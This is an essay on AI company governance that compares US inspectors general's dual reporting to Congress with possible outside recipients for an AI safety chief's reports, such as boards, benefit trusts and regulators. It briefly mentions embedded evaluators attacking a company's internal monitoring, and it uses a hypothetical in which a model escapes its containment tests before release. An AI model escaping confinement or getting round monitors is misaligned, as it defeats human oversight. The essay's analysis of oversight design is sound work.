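# Who could play Congress's part when an AI company's internal watchdog reports outward

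## Dual reporting, and why it needs a second principal

An inspector general is an official inside a US federal agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports what is wrong to both the head of the agency and Congress. Seventy federal bodies have one by law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The companies that build the most advanced AI systems employ people for comparable work. Safety teams test a model before its release, and outside specialists sometimes probe the company's defences. By default, their findings go to the management whose decisions they are examining, or to a board that depends on management for most of what it knows, and no outside body like Congress receives them.

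An internal watchdog is a person or office whose job is to examine their own organisation and report what is wrong. Under dual reporting, the watchdog answers to the head of the organisation and also reports to a body the head does not control. In economics, a principal is the party on whose behalf an agent works. A body outside management is a second principal if it receives the watchdog's reports and can act on them for its own reasons. An inspector general has two principals. It is an open question whether the safety staff of a private AI company could also have two, and who the second would be.

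### How the 1978 Act splits the reporting line

Federal agencies had auditors before they had inspectors general. In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in the units that were supposed to catch it. A House committee recommended putting those units under one official who ran no programmes and reported directly to the department's Secretary. That arrangement frees auditors from middle managers but not from the Secretary. Congress created an inspector general for the department in 1976, and two years later it passed the Inspector General Act, which set up twelve more across the government. The Senate committee behind the 1978 bill wanted to end the conflict of interest of having auditors work under the person whose programmes they audit.

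The Act still leaves the agency head partly in charge. *Government Organization and Employees*, the title of the U.S. Code that now contains the Act, places an inspector general under the "general supervision" of only the agency head, or the next officer in rank if the head delegates the job. That supervision has little force, because neither officer may stop the inspector general from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. There are limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement, according to *Inspectors General* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

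Findings reach Congress at different speeds. Twice a year the inspector general writes a report covering the previous six months, and the agency head must send it to the relevant committees within 30 days. The U.S. Code prescribes much of the report's content, including significant problems, earlier recommendations that the agency has not carried out, and any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office, such as by limiting its budget or delaying its access to information. By this route, a problem that surfaces on 1 October, the first day of a reporting period, may not reach a committee until the end of the following May.

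"Particularly serious or flagrant" problems have a faster route, which officials call the seven-day letter. The inspector general reports to the head immediately, and the head must pass the report to Congress within seven calendar days. In both cases, the agency head receives the report first and delivers it to Congress. He may attach comments, but he may not alter or withhold it. Since 2016, inspectors general have also sent documents recommending corrective action directly to the congressional committees, as well as to the head.

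The same principle applies to removing the watchdog. The President can remove about half of the inspectors general and the heads of their agencies can remove the rest, but for most of them, whoever does so must give Congress written reasons 30 days in advance. President Trump skipped that step when he removed 18 of them in early 2025, which suggests that a notice rule alone offers limited protection.

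Government auditing standards accept that an office inside the body it audits can be independent, provided the law protects it. One of the protections GAO lists is a duty to report regularly to "a legislative body or other independent governing body". Because this wording includes bodies other than legislatures, it is useful for thinking about who might fill Congress's role for a company.

### Advice that somebody else has to enforce

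Despite these protections, inspectors general can review, investigate and recommend, but they cannot compel an agency to act. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026) explains that GAO cannot either, although reporting an issue to Congress often prompts the agency to act. Inspectors general are currently tracking more than 12,000 open recommendations. That figure is weak evidence of defiance, since some recommendations are recent and agencies dispute others on reasonable grounds, but it does show how many can accumulate when agencies aren't obliged to follow them.

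Giving the watchdog the power to command would threaten its independence. An auditor who decides which recommendations the agency will implement has started to manage the agency, and GAO treats that as a threat to independence that no safeguard can reduce to an acceptable level. Laguarda (2021), in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight*, makes a related complaint that inspectors general who join their agencies in enforcing rules against the public become entangled with the offices they are supposed to check. A safety chief with a veto over releases would face a similar problem, because her next review would have to cover releases she had approved. A veto may still be worth having, but it would make her one of the people who decide, so somebody else would have to audit the decision.

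So a watchdog's influence comes from whoever reads its report and can act on it. When that reader controls the agency's budget and can question its head in public, the recommendations carry weight that the watchdog could never give them on its own.

Working for one principal while relying on another is uncomfortable. Laguarda cites Sherman Funk, a former State Department inspector general, who described the job as "straddling a barbed wire fence". Funk complained that people in Congress saw inspectors general as patsies who sold out to management, while managers saw them as finks who leaked to Congress. The Senate committee had foreseen this tension in 1978 and judged the arrangement worthwhile despite it. The tension may even be a sign that dual reporting is working, since a watchdog that management never suspects of reporting outward probably isn't doing so.

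### Where the reports go in an AI company

Internal audit is the closest corporate counterpart to the inspector general. As a technical term, it means a specific team, led by a chief audit executive and independent of senior management, that reports directly to the board of directors and continually assesses how well the organisation manages its risks. Most listed companies have such a team. In ordinary speech, the phrase can also mean any check that a company carries out on itself.

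Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, argued early on that AI developers should adopt the practice. From public information, he found no such team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. His main argument is that internal audit would keep directors better informed. Many directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them, and an executive whose career gains from a launch has a reason to play down its risks. A risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that account, for example by pointing out a flaw in the method behind it. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, costs money and depends on the people who do it, and that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits he described.

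By December 2025 the discussion had moved on to design. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers what an internal audit team would examine, who would staff it, how often it would report and what it would be allowed to see. It recommends a chief audit executive on the payroll who brings in outside specialists as needed, because employees know the company and can handle its secrets safely, while outsiders add skills and credibility. It also finds that giving auditors access to logs and code improves assurance but creates another way for secrets to leak.

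Their discussion of scope is the part most relevant to a dispute over a release. An audit can examine the model itself, the technical systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls, or governance, meaning who may approve a release and who may override an objection. Governance audits are the cheapest and go out of date most slowly, but they can miss what happens in the technical systems. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit bureau that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had written policies for handling security risks but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who reads only an AI company's release procedure could similarly miss a failure to follow it, and one who looks only at test results could miss that somebody ignored them.

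Regulation has begun to push in this direction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management and to report the results to the management body or an equivalent such as the board, but lets them decide how. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that existing checks went beyond particular technical claims to cover how a company governs itself.

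Other watchdogs are closer to management. A safety advisory group is a panel of staff that reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations. OpenAI created one in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, to help the company's leadership and board prepare for safety decisions. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the group's recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks. The group advises, as an inspector general does, but it has no statutory basis and does not report to a committee of Congress. However, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company, states that a safety committee on its board oversees this work across the whole organisation.

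Management can rearrange the oversight it sets up. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. Those groups may do the work well. But an agency head would need an act of Congress to do the same to an inspector general's office.

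An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access inside an AI company close to that of an employee. METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has supplied several. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, according to its *Updates*. These evaluators report to the company and, as far as their terms of access allow, to the public. The public can see less than the evaluator does. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a check on one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR saw five passages that readers of the published report could not. Publication is a real advantage over a memo to the chief executive, but a second principal must be able to act on a report as well as be alarmed by it.

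### A failed test, three weeks before release

In a hypothetical case, an AI company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its safety chief runs containment tests, which check whether the model stays inside the computing environment its developers confined it to. The model gets out. She reports the failure in writing to the chief executive and recommends delaying the release until her team has found and fixed the cause. He decides that the test was unrealistic and that monitoring would catch any real escape, and he keeps the release date.

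He might be right, since tests do go wrong and safety staff can be too cautious. But if he is her only reader, nobody will check his reasoning before the release. He would lose sales and ground to competitors if the release were delayed, yet he alone decides whether the evidence justifies a delay, and he need not write down his reasons. If she persists, he can move her to another post, again without explaining himself to anyone. She can argue once more, resign, or take the matter outside at some risk to her career. Each of those depends on her courage, and a safety system should not rely on that. The arrangement may also change what she writes. GAO gives the fear of dismissal over an audit's contents as an example of a threat to an auditor's judgement.

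Suppose the company had a rule like the seven-day letter, so that the chief executive had to forward her report within a week, unaltered and with his comments. The second reader would then have two weeks to understand what the failed test means, or find someone independent who could explain it, and to judge whether the reply about monitoring answers it. It would also have to want a delay enough to quarrel with the chief executive over it, which is unlikely if it profits from the launch as much as he does. And it would need a way to force the delay, such as an order to hold the model back, control of money the company needs, or the authority to replace him.

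To meet these requirements, a second principal needs the power to force a change, an incentive to use that power, and the competence to understand the report. If it has all three, it may seldom have to force a change, because a chief executive who knows that his reasons will be sent with her report may well choose the delay himself.

The two-week window is too short even for a rapid audit review, the quick option for emerging risks, which Gomez and colleagues describe as taking six to eight weeks. On that timetable, the board would receive a careful account of the overruled test about a month after the model's release. A chief audit executive could still warn the directors on the first day that management had overridden a safety objection. The directors would then have to decide on incomplete evidence, as is usually the case when a watchdog's report matters most.

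Several bodies might serve as her second reader. Independent directors and shareholders already have legal powers over the company. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. A company may also have a benefit trust, which has no financial stake in it but holds special shares that let it choose directors for the sake of a public purpose. Outside the company there are regulators, Congress itself, and government safety institutes, which test advanced models but usually have no legal power over the developers. Such an institute might understand the safety chief's report better than any of the others but be unable to stop the release.

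## What Congress supplies, and how reliably

Congress controls an agency's budget. It can also question the agency's head in public, hold up his colleagues' appointments, and rewrite the laws he works under. Whether it uses these powers depends on who its members are, whether they belong to the President's party, and whether anyone there has read the watchdog's report. Anyone looking for a substitute for Congress at an AI company therefore needs to know how Congress behaves as well as what it is allowed to do.

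### The powers behind the report

Congress decides each year what an agency may spend, and it gives the watchdog's own budget some protection. It funds inspectors general at the larger agencies through a separate account, so that the agency head cannot easily move the money elsewhere. The budget procedure also makes it harder to underfund the office unnoticed. The President must show Congress the inspector general's original request alongside his own, with any comment from the inspector general that the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the work. Thirty inspectors general at smaller bodies have no separate account, and the Congressional Research Service warns that agencies may find it easier to reallocate their funds.

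Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. A chairman who wants a hearing can usually hold one. Subpoenas are less reliable, because if an official resists, the committee must ask a court to enforce the subpoena or refer the matter for prosecution to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after the President he had served had left office.

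The Senate confirms 35 of the 70 inspectors general, and agency heads appoint the other 35. Confirmation gives senators leverage well beyond those 35 posts, since they can hold up unrelated nominees until they get what they want. In June 2020 Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, blocked two of President Trump's nominees until the White House explained why it had removed two inspectors general, which it eventually did. Hempowicz (2021) pointed out in *Restoring Independence*, testimony for the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, that the reasons arrived long after the legal deadline and that one of them contradicted what the President had said earlier. Still, a single senator from the President's own party had got more out of the White House than the legal requirement alone had.

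New legislation is the strongest of these tools and usually the slowest. Congress has substantially amended the Inspector General Act four times, in 1988, 2008, 2016 and 2022. Each amendment needed the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto, which gives him a large say in the powers of the inspectors general who examine his administration.

Congress's power is also limited. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General* (2021) notes that, apart from Senate confirmation and setting qualifications, Congress has no direct role in choosing or removing an inspector general. It cannot remove an agency head without impeachment, or make one carry out a recommendation without passing a law. A company's board has more direct power because it can replace the chief executive.

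### Why members of Congress bother

Members of Congress have institutional reasons to back inspectors general. They compete with the executive for control of policy, and they rely on inspectors general to find out what agencies are doing. They can also take credit for the results. Inspectors general estimated that they returned $17 for every dollar spent on them in fiscal year 2020, though Hempowicz, who cites the figure, warns that they calculated it themselves. A senator can announce recovered money in a press release, but it is much harder to take credit for an accident that never happened, so electoral incentives may not be enough to interest politicians in AI safety.

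The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, explained how these incentives affect the way Congress watches agencies. They argued that scholars who complained that Congress neglected oversight were looking for the wrong kind. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress, on its own initiative, checks a sample of an agency's work for violations of what Congress intended. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it responds when they do.

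On this account, legislators should prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, a member may spend weeks on a problem that no voter cares about, and patrols miss a great deal because they only sample. With an alarm, other people do the searching, and the member hears about the problem from a constituent who will be grateful for help.

An inspector general combines the two, since he patrols the agency so that members don't have to and can raise the alarm when he finds something. The six-monthly report is closer to a patrol log, while the seven-day letter is an alarm. Members seem to give the six-monthly reports little attention, much as McCubbins and Schwartz would predict. Hempowicz told a House subcommittee that many of them go unread by their intended readers, partly because the law requires inspectors general to include 22 items, some of them redundant. Five former inspectors general advising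 her organisation all complained about how much of their offices' time the reports took.

Congress prefers to wait for alarms, but it will patrol when its members expect to benefit and have the staff. In *Keeping a Watchful Eye*, Aberbach (1990) counted the days that congressional committees spent on oversight hearings in the first half of selected years. The count rose from 146 in 1961 to 587 in 1983, or from about 8 per cent of all hearing days to about 25 per cent.

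A more serious weakness of alarms is that somebody has to be in a position to raise them. Farmers notice when a subsidy office stops paying, but nobody outside an AI company would notice that a model had failed its containment tests. In the hypothetical case of the overruled safety chief, everyone who knows about the failure works for the man who overruled her. A legislature that waits for complaints would hear nothing until she or a colleague spoke up or the model escaped.

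Party politics also affects whether members respond. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2016) estimated that 20 extra days of investigative hearings in a month lowered the President's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. This gives his opponents in Congress a reason to hold such hearings and his allies a reason to avoid them.

Studies have differed on whether Congress investigates more under divided government, when the President's party does not control both chambers. *Divided We Govern* (Mayhew 1991) found that divided control made little difference. It covered 31 investigations between 1946 and 1990, each of which put its subject on the front page of the New York Times on at least 20 days. *Divided We Quarrel* (Parker and Dull 2009) included less famous investigations and covered 1947 to 2004. It found more investigations under divided government, and more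 intensive ones, though the effect depended on the period and the parties. Kriner and Schickler, using nearly 12,000 days of investigative hearings going back to 1898, found the effect mainly in the House. These findings can be reconciled if the biggest scandals force any Congress to act and party control matters more in other cases, which would include a technical warning about something that has not yet gone wrong.

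Congress can still oversee the executive branch actively when one party controls both Congress and the White House. Milligan (2005), in the Boston Globe article *Congress Reduces Its Oversight Role*, compared the House's main oversight committee in two such periods. The committee held 135 oversight hearings under Democrats in 1993–94 and 37 under Republicans in 2003–04. Two Congresses are too few to support a general rule, but such a large gap under the same formal conditions suggests that the amount of oversight depends heavily on who runs the committee.

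### Knowing enough to disagree

Most members of Congress are generalists who depend on others to tell them whether an agency's explanation makes sense. They have committee staff, the Congressional Research Service and GAO, which can also check an inspector general's work. In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical subjects, and the House cut its committee staff by about a third. The remaining support is adequate for many purposes because the inspector general has already done most of the analysis. The second principal has to follow the argument and know whom to ask when the agency disputes it.

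Without that help, its authority may be empty. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from actual control over the decision. In its model, a principal must choose between several projects, some of them disastrous. If she learns enough to tell them apart, she picks the one she wants. If she doesn't, but her interests overlap enough with those of a better-informed agent, she accepts the agent's recommendation because choosing blindly would be worse.

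Suppose the principal learns enough to decide for herself with probability *E*, and the agent learns enough to make a recommendation with probability *e*. The agent's recommendation prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If we invent values of 0.1 for *E* and 0.9 for *e*, the agent effectively makes the decision 81 per cent of the time, although he has no formal right to make it. A board that can veto a release but learns about the model from the chief executive is in much the same position as the principal.

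Close supervision also has a drawback in the model, because an agent who expects his principal to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. A second principal should therefore be well informed but intervene fairly rarely, which is roughly what Congress was trying to achieve with the seven-day letter.

A watchdog is an easy source of information for the principal, but only if he reports what he finds. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) examines why he might not. In its model, a supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something an agent would rather hide from the principal. The supervisor can suppress the proof but cannot forge it. The agent can offer him as much as concealment is worth to the agent to keep quiet. To prevent this, the principal must either reward honest reporting at least as generously or reduce what the agent stands to gain from concealment. Both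 measures reduce the principal's gain from having a supervisor.

A watchdog might stay silent in return for friendship, promotion or being left in post, as well as for money. The Congressional Research Service notes a concern that acting inspectors general who want the permanent job have a reason not to report problems. Some inspectors general and their staff disagreed when GAO surveyed them, pointing out that acting heads are usually career employees with the same powers and professional standards. Both views may be right, since career officials can have high standards and still want promotion.

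Dual reporting makes this sort of bargain harder to strike, because someone outside the agency wants the information and may reward the person who supplies it. But legislators can join the bargain too, and one from the President's party may want the report suppressed as much as the agency head does. Three disputes since 2010 help to show how often Congress resists that temptation.

### The Justice Department's files, 2010 to 2016

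In August 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general asked the FBI for grand jury records. The FBI refused, apparently because it believed that grand jury secrecy rules overrode the Inspector General Act. Grassley and Conyers (2014), a Republican senator and a Democratic congressman, protested that the refusal went against the FBI's own past practice and that of every other part of the department that had received the request. FBI lawyers also objected to handing over wiretap and credit records, and named about ten other categories of information that they thought the inspector general had no right to see.

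In *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, Horowitz (2015), the inspector general, said his office eventually obtained the records it needed in each disputed review, but sometimes months late, and usually only after he took the matter to senior officials himself. Before he could get grand jury, wiretap or credit records, the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General had to decide that the review would help them manage the department.

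In December 2014 Congress tried using its control of money, adding a clause to the department's funding law that barred it from spending any of the funds on denying the inspector general timely access to records. The FBI kept to its legal position, and Horowitz's office reported four violations. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, issued an opinion concluding that neither the Act's grant of access to "all records" nor the spending clause was explicit enough to override the separate secrecy laws.

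The department had a reasonable argument, since grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and people whom prosecutors never charge. Perkins and Uriarte (2015), testifying for the department, described a procedure it had introduced that April to get the disputed material to the inspector general promptly. But Horowitz worried about the precedent, because more than 1,000 laws restrict disclosure of some kind and other agencies had begun to make similar arguments. The Commerce Department's inspector general could not complete an audit because the agency's lawyers feared that releasing the records would break another law.

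Congress settled the matter in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which gives inspectors general access to their agencies' records despite other laws, unless Congress has expressly limited that access. This was a clear victory, but it came six years after the first refusal and in favourable conditions. Republicans controlled at least one chamber for nearly the whole dispute, under a Democratic President, and many Democrats agreed with them. Forty-seven inspectors general had also written to Congress together.

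Congress did not enact some other proposals, even though they had broad support. In *Safeguarding Inspector General Independence and Integrity*, Horowitz was still asking in 2021 for the power to compel testimony from former officials, because officials can avoid an interview by resigning. The inspectors general had backed the idea since the first year of the Obama administration, and Hempowicz notes that the House had passed it unanimously in 2018.

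### The intelligence complaint, 2019 to 2022

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, that President Trump was using his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. Atkinson judged the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, within the 14 days the law allowed. Maguire then had seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees, but he held it back. Justice Department lawyers had advised that the complaint fell outside the statute because it did not concern an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

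On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, though he did not send it to them himself. That was enough for Congress to get it. The Democratic chairman of the House committee issued a subpoena, the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release, and members could read it on 25 September, about six weeks after the officer had filed it.

Their response to it depended heavily on party. The Democratic House impeached the President in December, almost entirely along party lines. The Republican Senate acquitted him in February 2020, with one Republican voting to convict on one of the two charges. Some people regard the acquittal as a failure of oversight, and others as a sensible judgement that the conduct did not justify removal. On either view, the reporting line did most of what one could ask of it, because Congress received the warning, understood it and had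 to decide in public what to do about it.

Congress did less for the watchdog. On 3 April 2020 the President notified Congress that he was removing Atkinson, saying he had lost confidence in him. The President put Atkinson on leave immediately, so the 30-day notice period gave Congress time to object but did not let Atkinson keep working. Eight senators from both parties wrote to ask for detailed reasons. According to Hempowicz, the President fired or replaced four inspectors general within a few months that year. President Obama had also removed one in 2009 with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence.

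In 2022 Congress amended the law to require a President to give a "substantive rationale" for removing an inspector general, with detailed reasons specific to the case. The amendment also limits when he can put an inspector general on leave and who may fill the post temporarily. These changes were sensible responses to the weaknesses exposed in 2020, but they came more than two years too late for Atkinson. They also still let a President remove an inspector general for almost any reason, as long as he gives it in writing. Congressional Research Service (2025) places the procedure somewhere between removal without limits and removal only for cause.

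### The mass removal of January 2025

The new rules failed their first serious test on 24 January 2025, when President Trump removed inspectors general without notice in the first week of his second term. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 removals, one more than press reports and Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026). Those dismissed included all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The White House told them in a two-sentence email that the reason was "changing priorities".

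Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the President had broken the law, as Law & Crime reported, but she refused to reinstate them. Reinstatement required them to show irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that losing 30 days of work did not qualify. The President could have sent Congress the proper notice and lawfully removed them a month later. On her reasoning, because Congress required a President only to wait 30 days and explain himself, it gave inspectors general roughly 30 days of protection.

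Judge Reyes left other remedies undecided and paused the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on the President's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided in June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's judgment against the President. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, explain that the President must be able to remove his "subordinates", but that the ruling left it unclear which lower-ranking officers Congress may still protect. The first district judge to consider that question upheld the protections. In July 2026, almost 18 months after the inspectors general were dismissed, Judge Reyes was still setting dates for the parties to discuss their next motions, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

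Since the court would not restore the watchdogs, it was up to Congress to impose some consequence on the President for removing them. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the eight plaintiffs. Senate committees heard from staff in the affected offices in March 2025, according to Lawfare. But by June the Senate was also advancing the President's nominees for two of the posts that the plaintiffs said were still theirs. In the House, Garcia (2025) and other Democrats on the Oversight Committee accused the administration of depriving inspectors general of resources and pressed agency heads for answers, but as the minority they could not issue subpoenas.

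Congress had more success in a dispute over money. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release funds Congress had approved for the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains inspectors general, coordinates their work and investigates complaints against them. The council effectively shut for more than a month. Its public library of reports went offline, along with some inspectors general's websites and fraud-reporting forms. Senators Collins and Grassley, the Republican chairs of the Appropriations and Judiciary committees, objected that this defied Congress's intentions. In November the budget office released nearly $4.3 million, according to The Maine Wire's *After Collins and Grassley Turn Up the Heat, OMB Unlocks $4.3MM* (2025). The following January, Bogardus (2026) reported in *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver* that a spending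 package then moving through Congress would spare three agencies' inspectors general severe cuts by keeping their funding roughly level.

The senators' party had not changed between January and November. But they may have cared more about the withheld money than about the inspectors general, because Congress had decided to spend it and one of them led the committee responsible for that decision. Releasing the money was also a small, specific request that the White House could grant without giving up anything it valued, whereas reinstating the inspectors general would have meant accepting scrutiny it had just got rid of.

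Some members of Congress, however, then moved to abolish the council. In July 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would do so and transfer some of the council's duties to the White House budget office (House Oversight Committee, *Markup Wrap Up*). The replacement text in Comer (2026), *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, would also abolish it. These members had a real grievance. According to House Oversight Committee (2026), GAO found that the council's Integrity Committee, which handles allegations against inspectors general, regularly missed its required updates to Congress on investigations lasting more than 150 days. But the bill would give some responsibility for overseeing watchdogs to the office that had cut off the council's money a year earlier. In a letter published by the Project On Government Oversight (2026), former inspectors general accepted that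 the system needed improvement but asked Congress to reject the bill.

Inspector general offices have shrunk. Public Citizen puts their overall staff loss at about 12 per cent, and the Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis in which some offices published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of fiscal year 2026. At one point, more than three quarters of the inspector general posts that Presidents fill were vacant, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump's firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency*. Members of the U.S. House asked GAO to examine how the vacancies were affecting the offices' work.

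The President's appointments have raised another problem. Broadwater (2026), in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*, reported that some of the new inspectors general had openly political backgrounds and were pursuing alleged fraud in the states instead of examining their own agencies. In Tirole's model, the agent has to pay the supervisor to stay silent, but he wouldn't need to if he could choose a supervisor who was already on his side.

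There is also some evidence of pressure on the reporting line itself. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) cited reports that the administration had removed the acting inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency for trying to give information to Congress and prosecutors. By August 2026 Congress had not substantially amended the Act in response to any of this, and the last substantial amendment was still the 2022 one that the President had ignored.

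### Why the chances multiply

These disputes suggest a test for the bodies that might play Congress's part at an AI company. A warning makes a difference only if the second principal receives it, understands it and acts on it. Failure at any step is enough to defeat the warning, so the chances multiply:

chance of a response = chance of receiving × chance of understanding × chance of acting

The second figure is the chance that the outside body understands a warning it has received, and the third is the chance that it acts on a warning it has understood. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety chief's report has a 0.9 chance of reaching an outside body, which then has a 0.5 chance of understanding it and, if it does, a 0.2 chance of acting. The chance that her warning leads to anything is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, or about one in eleven, even though none of the three figures looks hopeless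 by itself.

The same illustrative numbers show where an improvement would do most good:

| Change | Calculation | Chance of a response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Receiving rises by 0.1 | 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Understanding rises by 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.108 |
| Acting rises by 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.135 |

The same improvement raises the total most when made at the weakest link. A perfect reporting channel would raise the total only from 0.09 to 0.10, while a body certain to act on whatever it understood would raise it to 0.45. Reporting duties are the easiest part to write into a law or a company policy, and reformers may be tempted to stop there. But an improvement of a tenth may be much harder to make at one link than at another. Hiring two engineers to read reports, for example, is easier than giving a body a reason to quarrel with a company it depends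 on.

A body's competence determines its chance of understanding a report, while its chance of acting on the report depends on having both power and incentive. A body that could stop a release but would choose to only one time in five scores 0.2 for acting. The score is zero if the body can neither stop a release nor influence anyone who can, however good its engineers are.

The links also affect one another, which simple multiplication can hide. In 2019 the attempt to withhold the complaint probably made Congress more determined to read it and act on it. One link can also weaken another, since staff who see a body ignore several warnings may stop sending them. The calculation also assumes that a warning exists, but the Justice Department's inspector general spent six years arguing about the records he needed to know whether there was anything to warn about.

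A low chance of action also weakens deterrence. If the chief executive expects the outside body to respond with probability 0.09, and he considers only his own gains and losses, he will choose to delay only if the penalty for being caught is more than eleven times what he gains from releasing on schedule. Few second principals could impose a penalty that large. If the probability of a response rose to 0.45, the penalty would need to be only a little over twice the gain.

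In January 2025 Congress had no difficulty with the first two links. The dismissals were public within hours, and anyone could understand that the President had skipped the notice. But Congress lacked a majority that wanted to act. In 2019 the House had such a majority, but the Senate did not. The records dispute took six years even with support from both parties.

The benchmark for a private substitute should therefore be Congress's actual performance, which is uneven and slow even when it does better than usual. An independent board or a regulator could improve on that record without being exceptional. But the safety chief has three weeks before the release, and in 2019 Congress took six weeks just to obtain the complaint, even with a hostile House and a unanimous Senate demanding it.

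## Independent directors and board safety committees

Unlike Congress, a board of directors can meet within days and dismiss a chief executive by majority vote. The obvious second recipient for an overruled safety chief's reports is therefore an independent director, meaning one who does not work for the company or have significant business ties to it. Companies already use a form of dual reporting that relies on such directors, but lawmakers designed its legal protections mainly to shield investors from false financial accounts.

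### The auditor's two reporting lines

A company's chief audit executive usually has two superiors. She answers to a senior manager, often the chief executive, on administrative matters such as expenses and office space, and to the audit committee, a small group of directors, on the substance of her work. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body, the board approves her audit plan and budget and has a say in her appointment and removal. The chief executive can make her work difficult, but he shouldn't be able to cancel an awkward audit or dismiss her on his own.

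Congress strengthened audit committees after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, every member of a listed company's audit committee must be independent and may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee appoints the outside auditor and can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. It must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about accounting and auditing.

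A bookkeeper who discovers invented sales can therefore reach the directors without going through the chief executive. The Act doesn't guarantee the safety chief the same route, because a failed containment test isn't an accounting matter. A company could easily open the channel to safety complaints, but the Act doesn't require it to. These rules also don't cover most private companies, which still included OpenAI in late 2026. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Once listed, it would have to follow the audit committee rules, but it wouldn't necessarily need an internal auditor. The New York Stock Exchange requires its companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, whose governance rules Anthropic's filing refers to, withdrew a similar proposal in 2013.

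An independent committee can still fail. A former accounting professor chaired Enron's, but the committee relied on what managers and the outside auditor told it.

### A duty to listen

Directors who pay no attention to safety may be breaking the law. The leading cases come from Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, including the operating companies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Caremark* (1996) arose after a healthcare company paid about $250 million over conduct that included illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to notice the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen held that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing them important information. Caremark's board apparently had one, so he thought the claim weak and approved a settlement in which the directors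 paid nothing. He called the argument against them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his approach, holding that directors are liable if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. According to the complaint, managers had received a series of worrying test results, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report such results. The directors' lawyers replied that the company had followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead,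 holding that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and that the directors had to make an effort to monitor it themselves.

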